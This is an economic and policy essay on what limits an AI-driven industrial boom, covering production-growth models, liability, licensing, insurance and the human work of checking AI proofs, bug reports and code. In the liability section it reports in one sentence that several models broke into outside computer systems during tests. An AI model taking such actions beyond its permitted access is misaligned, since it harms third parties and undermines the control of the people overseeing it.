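Today nobody would build twice as many factories in a year, because there would be no one to work in them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, asks what would happen if machines could do the work. He assumes that an AI able to do any remote job could also control a robot, and that factories would otherwise use American production methods from 2017. He thinks robots have mainly lacked a mind to direct them, since industrial arms have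 been stronger and more precise than people for half a century, and people have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery.

Suppose an economy has $100 of machines and buildings and makes $110 of goods a year. Making the goods uses up $30 of materials and energy, people consume $64, and $10 replaces worn-out machines. That leaves $6 for new machines, so the economy grows 6 percent a year and doubles in about twelve years. If robots did all the work and the $64 went into new machines too, the economy would grow 70 percent a year and double in 16 months.

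Binder calculates how fast 402 industries could grow together if robots and computer chips replaced workers. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables that record the equipment and buildings it owns. A steel mill, for example, needs ore, power and furnaces, and furnace makers need steel. He then applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which all the industries in such a system can grow without any of them running short. Binder finds that output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years when he includes construction time.

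The result holds up well against several objections. Robots and chips are such a small part of total output that making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the growth rate. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so costlier ore also has little effect. If people took half of the output for their own use, the rest would still double every 20 months. Giving up fossil fuels would slow growth more, to a doubling time closer to two years than one, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants take more capital to build.

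This speed assumes that the economy is already automated. Binder also simulates the transition from today's economy, using 71 broader sectors, and finds that total output would take several years to double. Electricity is one of the slower sectors because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. It doubles in about four years, then again in another two.

Global electricity demand would have to grow 19 percent a year to double in four years. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts growth of 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027, at which rate demand doubles in about 19 years. A four-year doubling doesn't look physically absurd, because China came fairly close with human workers, roughly doubling its electricity generation between 2002 and 2007. But China started from a low level, had plenty of people to hire, and had a government that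 wanted the power plants and could overrule most objections to them.

In Binder's simulation, a planner decides how much of each industry's output to consume and how much to invest. Real investors don't coordinate like this. Binder argues that capital would flood in because automated factories would be so profitable, and he estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks. That is a strong incentive, but turbine makers with years of orders are still reluctant to expand, because their decision depends on whether the orders will last. Investors would have to believe in the boom before it happened, at least for the equipment that takes longest to make.

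The calculation leaves out permits. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the build-out but thinks that somewhere would allow it. If a permit takes four years but developers can apply four years ahead, the wait delays the start of the boom but hardly slows it afterwards, since an application ties up little steel or machinery. But if the economy doubled every year or two, the number of applications would too, and an office with the same number of staff, reading at the same speed, would soon hold up the build-out. AI could do much of that reading if the law allowed it.

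### People with AI instructions, then robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a similar three-stage process in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. People first do physical work directed by AI. Robots then take over, and robot factories build more robot factories. Finally, very small machines build things at the scale of atoms.

The first stage needs no new robots. Workers might wear cameras and microphones while an AI watches, gives advice and coordinates projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold:

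- More productive workers would double it, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better-run companies would triple it, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- More manual workers would double it again, as people whose office jobs had disappeared moved into physical work.

These multiply to 12, which they round down. Even the rounded figure is probably too high. Besides better managers, top firms often have better machines, products or locations, which an AI giving advice through an earpiece can't copy. They may also employ many of the best workers, in which case multiplying the first two factors counts part of the gain twice. The third factor assumes that twice as many workers can be useful with existing equipment, perhaps by running night shifts. Making ten times as many goods would also require far more steel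 and electricity, and on Binder's timetable, electricity would take about six years to grow even fourfold. A doubling or tripling of output in places that are badly run today seems much more plausible than a tenfold increase everywhere.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly robots could double in number. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they use. They might need only one if factories ran day and night under better direction. A second method compares a robot's price with the value of its work. A $100,000 humanoid doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, and allowing for this brings the estimate back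 to about a year. Their final summary gives a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

The agreement with Binder adds little support, because the two estimates aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the first method, and both calculations divide what American industry produces by the capital it uses. If that ratio is misleading, for example because the newest factories depend on a few suppliers that can't expand, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

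Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as people learn to make robots more cheaply. They think the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. All the doublings together would fit into six years. If the first takes two years, they would fit into twelve. The early, slow doublings account for most of the time, so a permit or a turbine that delays those matters far more than anything later. (Such a series can't really go on forever. For the third stage, Davidson and Hadshar take the doubling times of fruit flies and rats as a rough guide to the limit, which suggests days or weeks. That tells us what biology can do with flies and rats, and rather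 little about factories.)

In the note, Davidson and Hadshar treat regulation mainly as a caveat. They say the first stage depends on rules and on how readily people adapt, and that people may choose not to automate fully. Their doubling times assume that none of this gets in the way and that investors keep paying for new factories.

### Cargo ships in 42 days

During the Second World War the United States removed most of the obstacles to building one product, merchant ships. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, was delivered at the end of 1941, 244 days after its keel was laid. The average construction time eventually fell to about 42 days. American yards delivered around 1 million deadweight tons of merchant ships in 1941, 8 million in 1942 and 19 million in 1943.

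The US Maritime Commission first paid for new shipyards and ordered hundreds of identical ships, so builders could expand without worrying about finding buyers. The ships followed an old British design with an outdated type of steam engine, which the Commission chose because the navy needed the turbine factories and many more firms could build the older engine. Yards also welded hulls instead of riveting them, and assembled large sections elsewhere while another ship still occupied the slipway. The 42-day figure therefore excludes the work done before the keel was laid.

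Historians often use these ships as an example of workers learning by doing. Peter Thompson, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), found that new equipment accounted for much of the improvement that earlier researchers had credited to learning, and that quality fell as yards sped up. Wartime merchant ships developed nearly 1,500 serious cracks, partly because the steel became brittle in cold water and a crack could run through a welded hull. A few ships broke in two. Liberty ships were also slow, at about 11 knots, which made them easier targets for submarines.

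Wartime production also took workers and materials from the rest of the economy. Employment in American shipyards rose from under 200,000 in 1940 to about 1.7 million in late 1943. The government stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942 and decided who could have steel. That July the Maritime Commission canceled a contract for 200 Liberty ships at a new yard in New Orleans because there wasn't enough steel to build them.

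Merchant shipbuilding grew much faster between 1941 and 1943 than Binder's automated economy would, and it did so with human workers. But American steel production rose only about 7 percent over those two years, and the shipyards got most of their extra steel from other industries. That would be impossible if every industry had to grow seventeenfold at once.

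## Liability and professional licensing

A working machine can go unused because nobody wants to be liable for the harm it might do. If a driverless car hits a cyclist or a program misreads a scan, the victim needs someone to sue who can pay. Many laws also allow only licensed people to do certain things. In the United States, only a licensed clinician can normally prescribe a drug, and only a lawyer can normally represent someone else in court. People can change these rules, and there is no natural limit on how quickly they can do so.

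Liability can deter a company from replacing doctors with an AI even if the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 500 of every 10,000 patients and an AI would misdiagnose 200. Some of those 200 would have been diagnosed correctly by a doctor, and they can sue. Most of the patients the AI spared from a doctor's error never find out. Liability for the doctors' 500 errors is also spread across hundreds of separately insured people, while one company could be liable for all 200 of the AI's errors. That company may decide not to enter the market, or to sell its system only as an assistant to a doctor who remains responsible.

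### A radiologist's day

Suppose a radiologist takes eight minutes to read a scan and write the report, and so finishes 60 in an eight-hour day. An AI then drafts every report, but the radiologist still has to look at the images and sign. If that takes three minutes, the radiologist finishes 160 a day, or 2.7 times as many. Further improvements in the AI raise that number only if they make the checking quicker. The hospital could spend its savings on more radiologists, as in Benjamin Jones's model, but training one in the United States takes about 13 years from the start of college.

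Now suppose the rules let the AI clear the 70 percent of scans in which it is confident that nothing is wrong. The radiologist reads only the rest, so one person can cover 533 scans a day, or 478 if they also spot-check one in twenty of the cleared scans. The rule change about triples the output with the same AI.

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, so if one person must still read every image, even a perfect AI can save at most half of the readings. A large trial of breast cancer screening there, called MASAI, came close to that limit. The trial randomized about 106,000 women and used an AI to sort images by risk, with only one radiologist reading most of the low-risk ones. This cut readings by 44 percent, and the radiologists found 29 percent more cancers.

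### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of automation removing a human supervisor. A robotaxi with a safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, so nearly all of the saving comes from removing the driver. Remote staff still help when a car encounters a situation it can't handle, but Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, said early in 2026 that it had about 70 on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars.

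Waymo operates its own fleet with its own software, so an injured person knows whom to sue. California requires such companies to prove that they can pay $5 million in damages. Responsibility is less clear when a car drives itself but its owner is supposed to supervise. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash, although the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

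Waymo had reached 14 cities by early September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The last steps before a public launch can go quickly, as they did in San Diego. In July, Waymo was about to remove its human supervisors there (Holt 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). California's regulator approved the service in August (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Waymo began admitting members of the public in September and opened to everyone on October 14 (Waymo 2026, *From the road*). Later that month, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But Waymo first offered driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, so it took almost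 six years to reach 14 cities.

Some big markets were still closed to robotaxis at the start of 2026, including New York, Boston and Washington. In February Governor Kathy Hochul of New York dropped a plan to allow them outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Better cars would not have changed the law by themselves, although a longer safety record might help persuade legislators.

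Waymo's safety record is good. The company calculated that, over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo chose that comparison, but insurance claims also suggest that its cars are safer. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have produced about 26. There is much less evidence on deaths, because US traffic kills only a little over one person per 100 million miles, so even 127 million miles is too few for a meaningful comparison. Waymo's cars have also made mistakes that most drivers wouldn't, such as repeatedly passing stopped school buses in Austin.

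A good overall safety record may not protect a company after one serious crash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had not been open about the dragging, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis a year later. Because the state was responding to Cruise's conduct as well as its technology, it is unclear whether a more candid company would have been suspended.

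### Medicine without a doctor

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI renew prescriptions by itself. The pilot, run with the company Doctronic, covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI works alone and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for the AI. Utah could move quickly because a 2024 law lets a state office temporarily waive rules for AI companies. Renewals are an easy place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug.

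Other states have instead restricted AI's role in health care. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. California doesn't let health insurers use AI alone to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary, so a licensed clinician has to make that decision. The California rule covers only refusals, so insurers can still use AI to approve treatments at once.

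Permission and insurance may not be enough to get medical AI adopted. In 2018 the FDA authorized a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, and its maker accepted liability for wrong diagnoses. Clinics have still been fairly slow to adopt it, probably in part because of how care is paid for. *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026) describes a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products. The report lists unsettled questions about liability, oversight and scope of practice (which acts each profession may perform), but suggests that payment may matter most. American insurers mostly pay for encounters with a clinician. Administrative AI, such as billing software, has spread faster because nobody regulates it and it makes money for its buyers.

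Limited pilots also produce evidence that is hard to get in any other way. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a simple model of this. Suppose using an AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if the AI is harmful, causes damage of 3 per period. If only one period counted, a government should allow the AI only if the chance of harm were below one in three. But if wide use in the first period would reveal the harm, and the government could then stop that use, allowing it is worthwhile up to a chance of about one in two. If the government couldn't stop it, full adoption would make sense only below about one in five.

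These thresholds depend on the assumption that harm shows up only through use. If researchers can find it in a laboratory, waiting looks better. Prescription renewals fit Gans's reversible case quite well, since Utah can end the pilot and send patients back to their doctors. An AI that had replaced most of a country's family doctors would be much harder to withdraw.

### What insurers will cover

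Insurance replaces the unpredictable cost of lawsuits with a regular premium, so a company that can buy it has less reason to insist that a human sign off on an AI's work. But insurers have been trying to limit what they owe for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI.

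Insurers worry more about many customers making the same mistake than about single mistakes. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about ten a year and will almost never see more than 25. Charging each business $2,500 raises $25 million a year, which will almost always cover the claims. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model and every claim comes from a single fault in it. The average cost is the same, but about once in a thousand years the insurer will owe $10 billion, 400 times what it collects in annual premiums.

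The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool's errors lead to a lawsuit. These specialist policies cap payouts, so they are more useful to a firm with a faulty chatbot than to one whose AI might shut down a hospital network. Claims data should make ordinary risks easier to price, as they have for robotaxis, but they won't help much with pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

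### What lawsuits did to medical implants

The most detailed evidence that liability can hold back a technology comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a few cents' worth of polymer per implant and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including heart valves and pacemakers, which had nothing to do with the failures.

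In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices, using applications from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because demand for those might have collapsed anyway. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patenting fell 36 percent relative to the other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers left.

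Implant patenting fell more at American companies than at foreign ones, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. If patients had lost faith in implants, foreign companies should have suffered just as much. FDA approvals also show a relative decline. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the value of any injuries that patients avoided. DuPont and the other suppliers kept inventing polymers at the same rate, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

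The implant case doesn't show that liability usually reduces innovation. Two earlier studies that Galasso and Luo review, one of them their own, found that companies facing more liability tended to spend more on research or patent more, partly because they looked for safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their later work on medical device lawsuits, found no slowdown in patenting and suggested that litigation led companies to develop safer products. The implant case was different because the risk fell on suppliers who earned little from implants and didn't control their design.

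An AI developer is in a similar position when it sells one general-purpose model to thousands of businesses. If hospitals provide 1 percent of its revenue and most of its lawsuits, it can refuse to sell to them. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen, especially if many of the customers are start-ups that would go bankrupt and leave their supplier to pay damages. Unlike DuPont, a developer can often make its product less likely to cause the harm.

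### Moving the bill to the developer

Liability often falls on whoever uses the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in a model bill for American states that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to customers who have little ability to test the models. Its bill would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if the victim can't prove negligence or a defect.

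Contracts don't cover third parties, and in 2026 several companies' models broke into outside computer systems during tests. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its sponsors released the text for discussion on December 2. Only one Republican backs it so far, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The sponsors' earlier announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the bill as a minimum standard that states could exceed, so developers might still face different rules in different states. A separate draft, the CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu,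 2026).

Developer liability could slow the adoption of AI or speed it up. A developer that has to pay for an agent's break-in has a strong reason to prevent one, and may hold back a useful agent until it has. But a hospital or bank might adopt AI sooner if it knew that the developer would pay for damage from behavior nobody asked for.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, took the opposite approach. VentureBeat (2025) described it as a conditional liability shield for developers that disclose how they train and specify their models. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals would have remained responsible for how they used the AI's advice. This arrangement would encourage developers to sell to professionals, but it would also give professionals a reason to keep checking every output, as with the three minutes per scan mentioned earlier.

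The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents with AI agents have led to renewed calls for one. The EU's revised product liability law, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, so people can claim for injuries from defective software without proving that anyone was careless.

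### Statutes that removed the block

Governments have removed liability as a bottleneck before, usually by limiting what companies owe and finding someone else to pay. In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power plants because a bad accident could bankrupt them and private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million. The cap is now roughly $16 billion, which would come from the plant's private insurance and a pool that all plant owners would have to pay into after a large accident. Compensation after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has come to several times that, so the public still bears a large part of the risk of the worst accidents.

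American utilities went on to build more than 100 reactors. The act probably made this possible by removing one bottleneck, but it couldn't keep construction going once costs rose and regulation tightened in the 1970s.

Childhood vaccines had a similar crisis in the 1980s, when parents sued over injuries they blamed on the whooping cough vaccine. Two of its three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that pays injured children without requiring proof of fault. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. Families have to apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they can't sue over a vaccine's design at all.

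Supply recovered, and companies also tested more new vaccines. Galasso and Luo cite a study by the economist Amy Finkelstein that linked three policies supporting existing vaccines to a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones. One of the policies was the 1986 protection, but the other two increased demand, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of liability.

Implants took longest to recover. In 1998, eight years after Vitek's bankruptcy, Congress exempted raw-material suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years after the exemption.

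AI would be harder to cover with one statute of this kind, because an AI agent can cause almost any kind of harm in almost any industry. A vaccine, by contrast, has a short list of known side effects, and a reactor has one owner and a known location. Separate laws for robotaxis, prescriptions and tax advice seem more likely to work, but each would face its own political fight.

### Protecting the public and protecting incomes

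Around 5 percent of American workers needed a license for their job in the 1950s, and about a quarter do now. The argument for licensing is that customers can't judge a surgeon or an electrician until it's too late. Some evidence supports this. When American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by several percent. But a White House review in 2015 found that most studies of licensing showed no improvement in quality, and that prices rose by 3 to 16 percent.

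Members of a profession often enforce the rules that keep competitors out. In the 2000s, shops in North Carolina began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. The state's dental board, made up mostly of practicing dentists, sent dozens of letters telling the shops to stop. Most of the complaints it had received were about the low prices, and few were about harm to customers. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that such a board could face antitrust claims if the state didn't actively supervise it.

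AI has already run into the licensing rules for lawyers. In 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have its "robot lawyer" tell a defendant what to say in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder dropped the plan after, by his account, state bar officials threatened him with prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission later found that DoNotPay had never tested whether its product worked as well as a lawyer, and the company paid $193,000. Customers did need protection, even though the threats look like lawyers protecting their trade, but a test of the product would have protected them better than a ban on everyone without a law degree.

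Unions can win similar protection by contract. About 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. The agreement that followed raised their pay by 62 percent over six years and kept a ban on fully automated terminals until 2030. The ban protects jobs and may not have reduced productivity much so far, since the International Transport Forum found in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than others. If AI makes automated cranes much better before 2030, those ports will have to wait for the contract to expire or pay the union to change it.

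## Checking AI's work and deciding to trust it

Even where the law doesn't require a licensed person to sign, someone usually has to decide whether an AI's answer is good enough to act on. AI has made proofs, programs and reports of software flaws very easy to produce, but in most fields checking them hasn't become easier nearly as fast.

Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can check 50 reports of possible security flaws a week. They receive 50, and ten turn out to be real. AI then raises the number of reports to 500 a week. If a fifth of them are still real, 100 real flaws now arrive each week, but the volunteers still find only ten. The backlog grows by 450 reports a week and reaches 23,400 after a year. If the volunteers check reports in the order they arrive, a new one then waits nine years.

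The volunteers may even find fewer flaws than before. If only 5 percent of the easily produced reports are real, they find two or three a week. An AI that ranked the reports well would help a lot, because volunteers who checked only real flaws would find 50 a week instead of ten. Even with perfect ranking, finding more than 50 would require faster checks, more people, or a willingness to act on unchecked reports.

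### Proofs a computer can check

Mathematics is a good place to study checking because a proof needs no laboratory, factory or permit. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day and published both versions on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

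Since a computer checks every step of a Lean proof, nobody has to read the proof to know that it is correct. People still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what mathematicians intended. How much work this takes depends on the length of the statement, and most statements are short. For example, OpenAI's models took 199 pages in October to prove a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the formal statement is nine lines long.

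Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean used to be a bottleneck, but it became much faster within a few months. In May 2026 Meta published formal versions of 26 textbooks that turned out to be full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In September a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the formalization had worked. By November Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours.

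The same tools are clearing a backlog of human proofs that need checking. The mathematician Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that he had proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, but the proof grew to more than 500 pages. It was formally verified in November 2026. The startup Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing another enormous proof, the classification of finite simple groups.

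AI can still produce proofs faster than anyone formalizes them. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of the problems came with a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Four days later, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs, and nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Repairs are normal in difficult mathematics, but few mathematicians have had to sort through hundreds of such papers at once.

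### Understanding, credit and refereeing

Mathematicians can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. OpenAI called its October 26 manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to understand them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen complains that an OpenAI paper in his own field explains routine steps at length but covers the one that matters too briefly. The paper came with a Lean proof, but this didn't help him understand the result.

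On September 11, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration about this problem, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But a solution used to be a sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medalists fear that AI companies are rushing to produce solutions for their own sake, leaving no time for this work.

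*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week. In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, pointed out that mathematicians already rely on arguments too long for any one person to absorb. It may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI produces, but he doesn't think that is necessarily a flaw.

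How much the delay matters outside mathematics depends on who uses the results next. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all 372 results would find new uses for the ideas, some of them practical. But he notes that people could also leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. This has begun on a small scale, as four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite the release's result on the Riemann zeta function. People can also catch up quickly. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, as Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. So human understanding may not hold up technology for long. But for the medalists, the goal is for people to understand the mathematics, and AI can at most help by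 teaching them.

Proof checkers can't determine who deserves credit for a proof. In September, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related questions with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from their work.

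The queue is most obvious in refereeing. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the last two years. For 2027, its public list shows 1,665. The program committee has 99 members, so if each paper needs three reviews, each member has to write or arrange about 50 reviews, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers. The increase is even larger in other fields. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000.

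The STOC committee expected a surge in submissions and changed the rules to make submitting harder and reviewing easier. Under the rules described in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, each author is limited to five papers, submissions are public under the authors' names, and reviewers can use AI to help check them. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

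The video is a clever filter because a reviewer can often tell within minutes whether someone understands a proof. But an author who explains a result badly may still have one that is correct and important. Even with the rules, there were more papers than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. If AI could referee every paper perfectly overnight, the conference would still last five days in June, and people could listen to only a limited number of talks.

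### Software flaws and the people who fix them

A mathematical result can wait for years without hurting anyone, but an unfixed software flaw is more urgent because an attacker may find it first. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities, so much of the work is finding out which ones matter.

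In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April, outside security firms check the flaws that Claude models report in open-source software. The firms had reviewed 5,008 by August 26 and 6,376 by November 2, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). That is about 20 a day. Over roughly the same weeks, the models added 11,813 findings, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), or almost nine times as many as the firms reviewed. Even if the models reported nothing more, reviewing the remaining 31,590 at this pace would take more than four years. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Glasswing*.

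Flaws that pass review join a second queue, where they wait for the software's maintainers to fix them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures as of May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

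Maintainers patched about three flaws a day over this period, while Anthropic reported 21 a day. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower number of patches, based on VulnCheck's reading of Anthropic's public ledger, which lists 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported. Cornelißen explains that the higher count of 629 patches also includes those from maintainers who never answered the report.

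VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, calls this a staggering failure. That seems too harsh, because many of the reports were only weeks old and the count leaves out whatever Glasswing's partners, such as Microsoft, fixed in their own products. But on either count, the great majority of the reported flaws are still open.

In October Anthropic began bypassing the first queue by having its OSS Scanner send unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, as Kovacs (2026) describes in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. Nearly 5,000 reports have gone out this way, and the maintainers now have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45. Of the first 34 he assessed or began to assess, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Experts have searched curl for flaws for many years, so less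 closely studied programs may benefit more from the scanner.

Ranking reports by severity hasn't helped maintainers much so far. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Volunteers can't use the ratings to decide where to start if nine in ten reports are marked urgent.

Repairs seem to go faster when whoever finds the flaw also controls the code. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Many of these may be trivial, so the comparison with 629 is loose. AI can also write the repairs. OpenAI built a system that found 948 flaws in Linux, confirmed them and generated patches, but Linux's maintainers still have to decide whether to accept each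 one.

They may have less time for such decisions. Software companies and researchers have usually kept a flaw private for about 90 days while someone fixes it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, because different models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret for months. Its ledger gives some support for this, since the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. A backlog of secret flaws therefore becomes more dangerous as AI improves, even if it stops growing. (Installing a patch once it exists is a separate wait.)

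### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers normally have a colleague read each change before they merge it into a shared program. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), a report by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, uses data from more than 10,000 developers to examine how AI affects this step. On teams that used AI heavily, developers merged 98 percent more changes, but reviews took 91 percent longer. If the review figure covers the whole time a change spends in review, almost four times as many changes were in review at any moment (1.98 times 1.91).

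Review slowed these teams down, but they still merged nearly twice as many changes. Some of the extra output may have got through because reviewers read less carefully. The average change was more than twice as large, and the number of bugs per developer rose 9 percent. Faros AI found no clear improvement at the company level. These are correlations, and teams that adopt AI early probably differ in other ways.

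The extra checking tends to fall to the people who can least be spared. In a 2025 study of open-source projects, Xu, Medappa and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, mostly raised the output of less experienced contributors. Core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code and wrote 19 percent less of their own. Newer models write much better code than Copilot did then, so each change should need less correction, but there are also far more changes.

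### Using AI without trusting it

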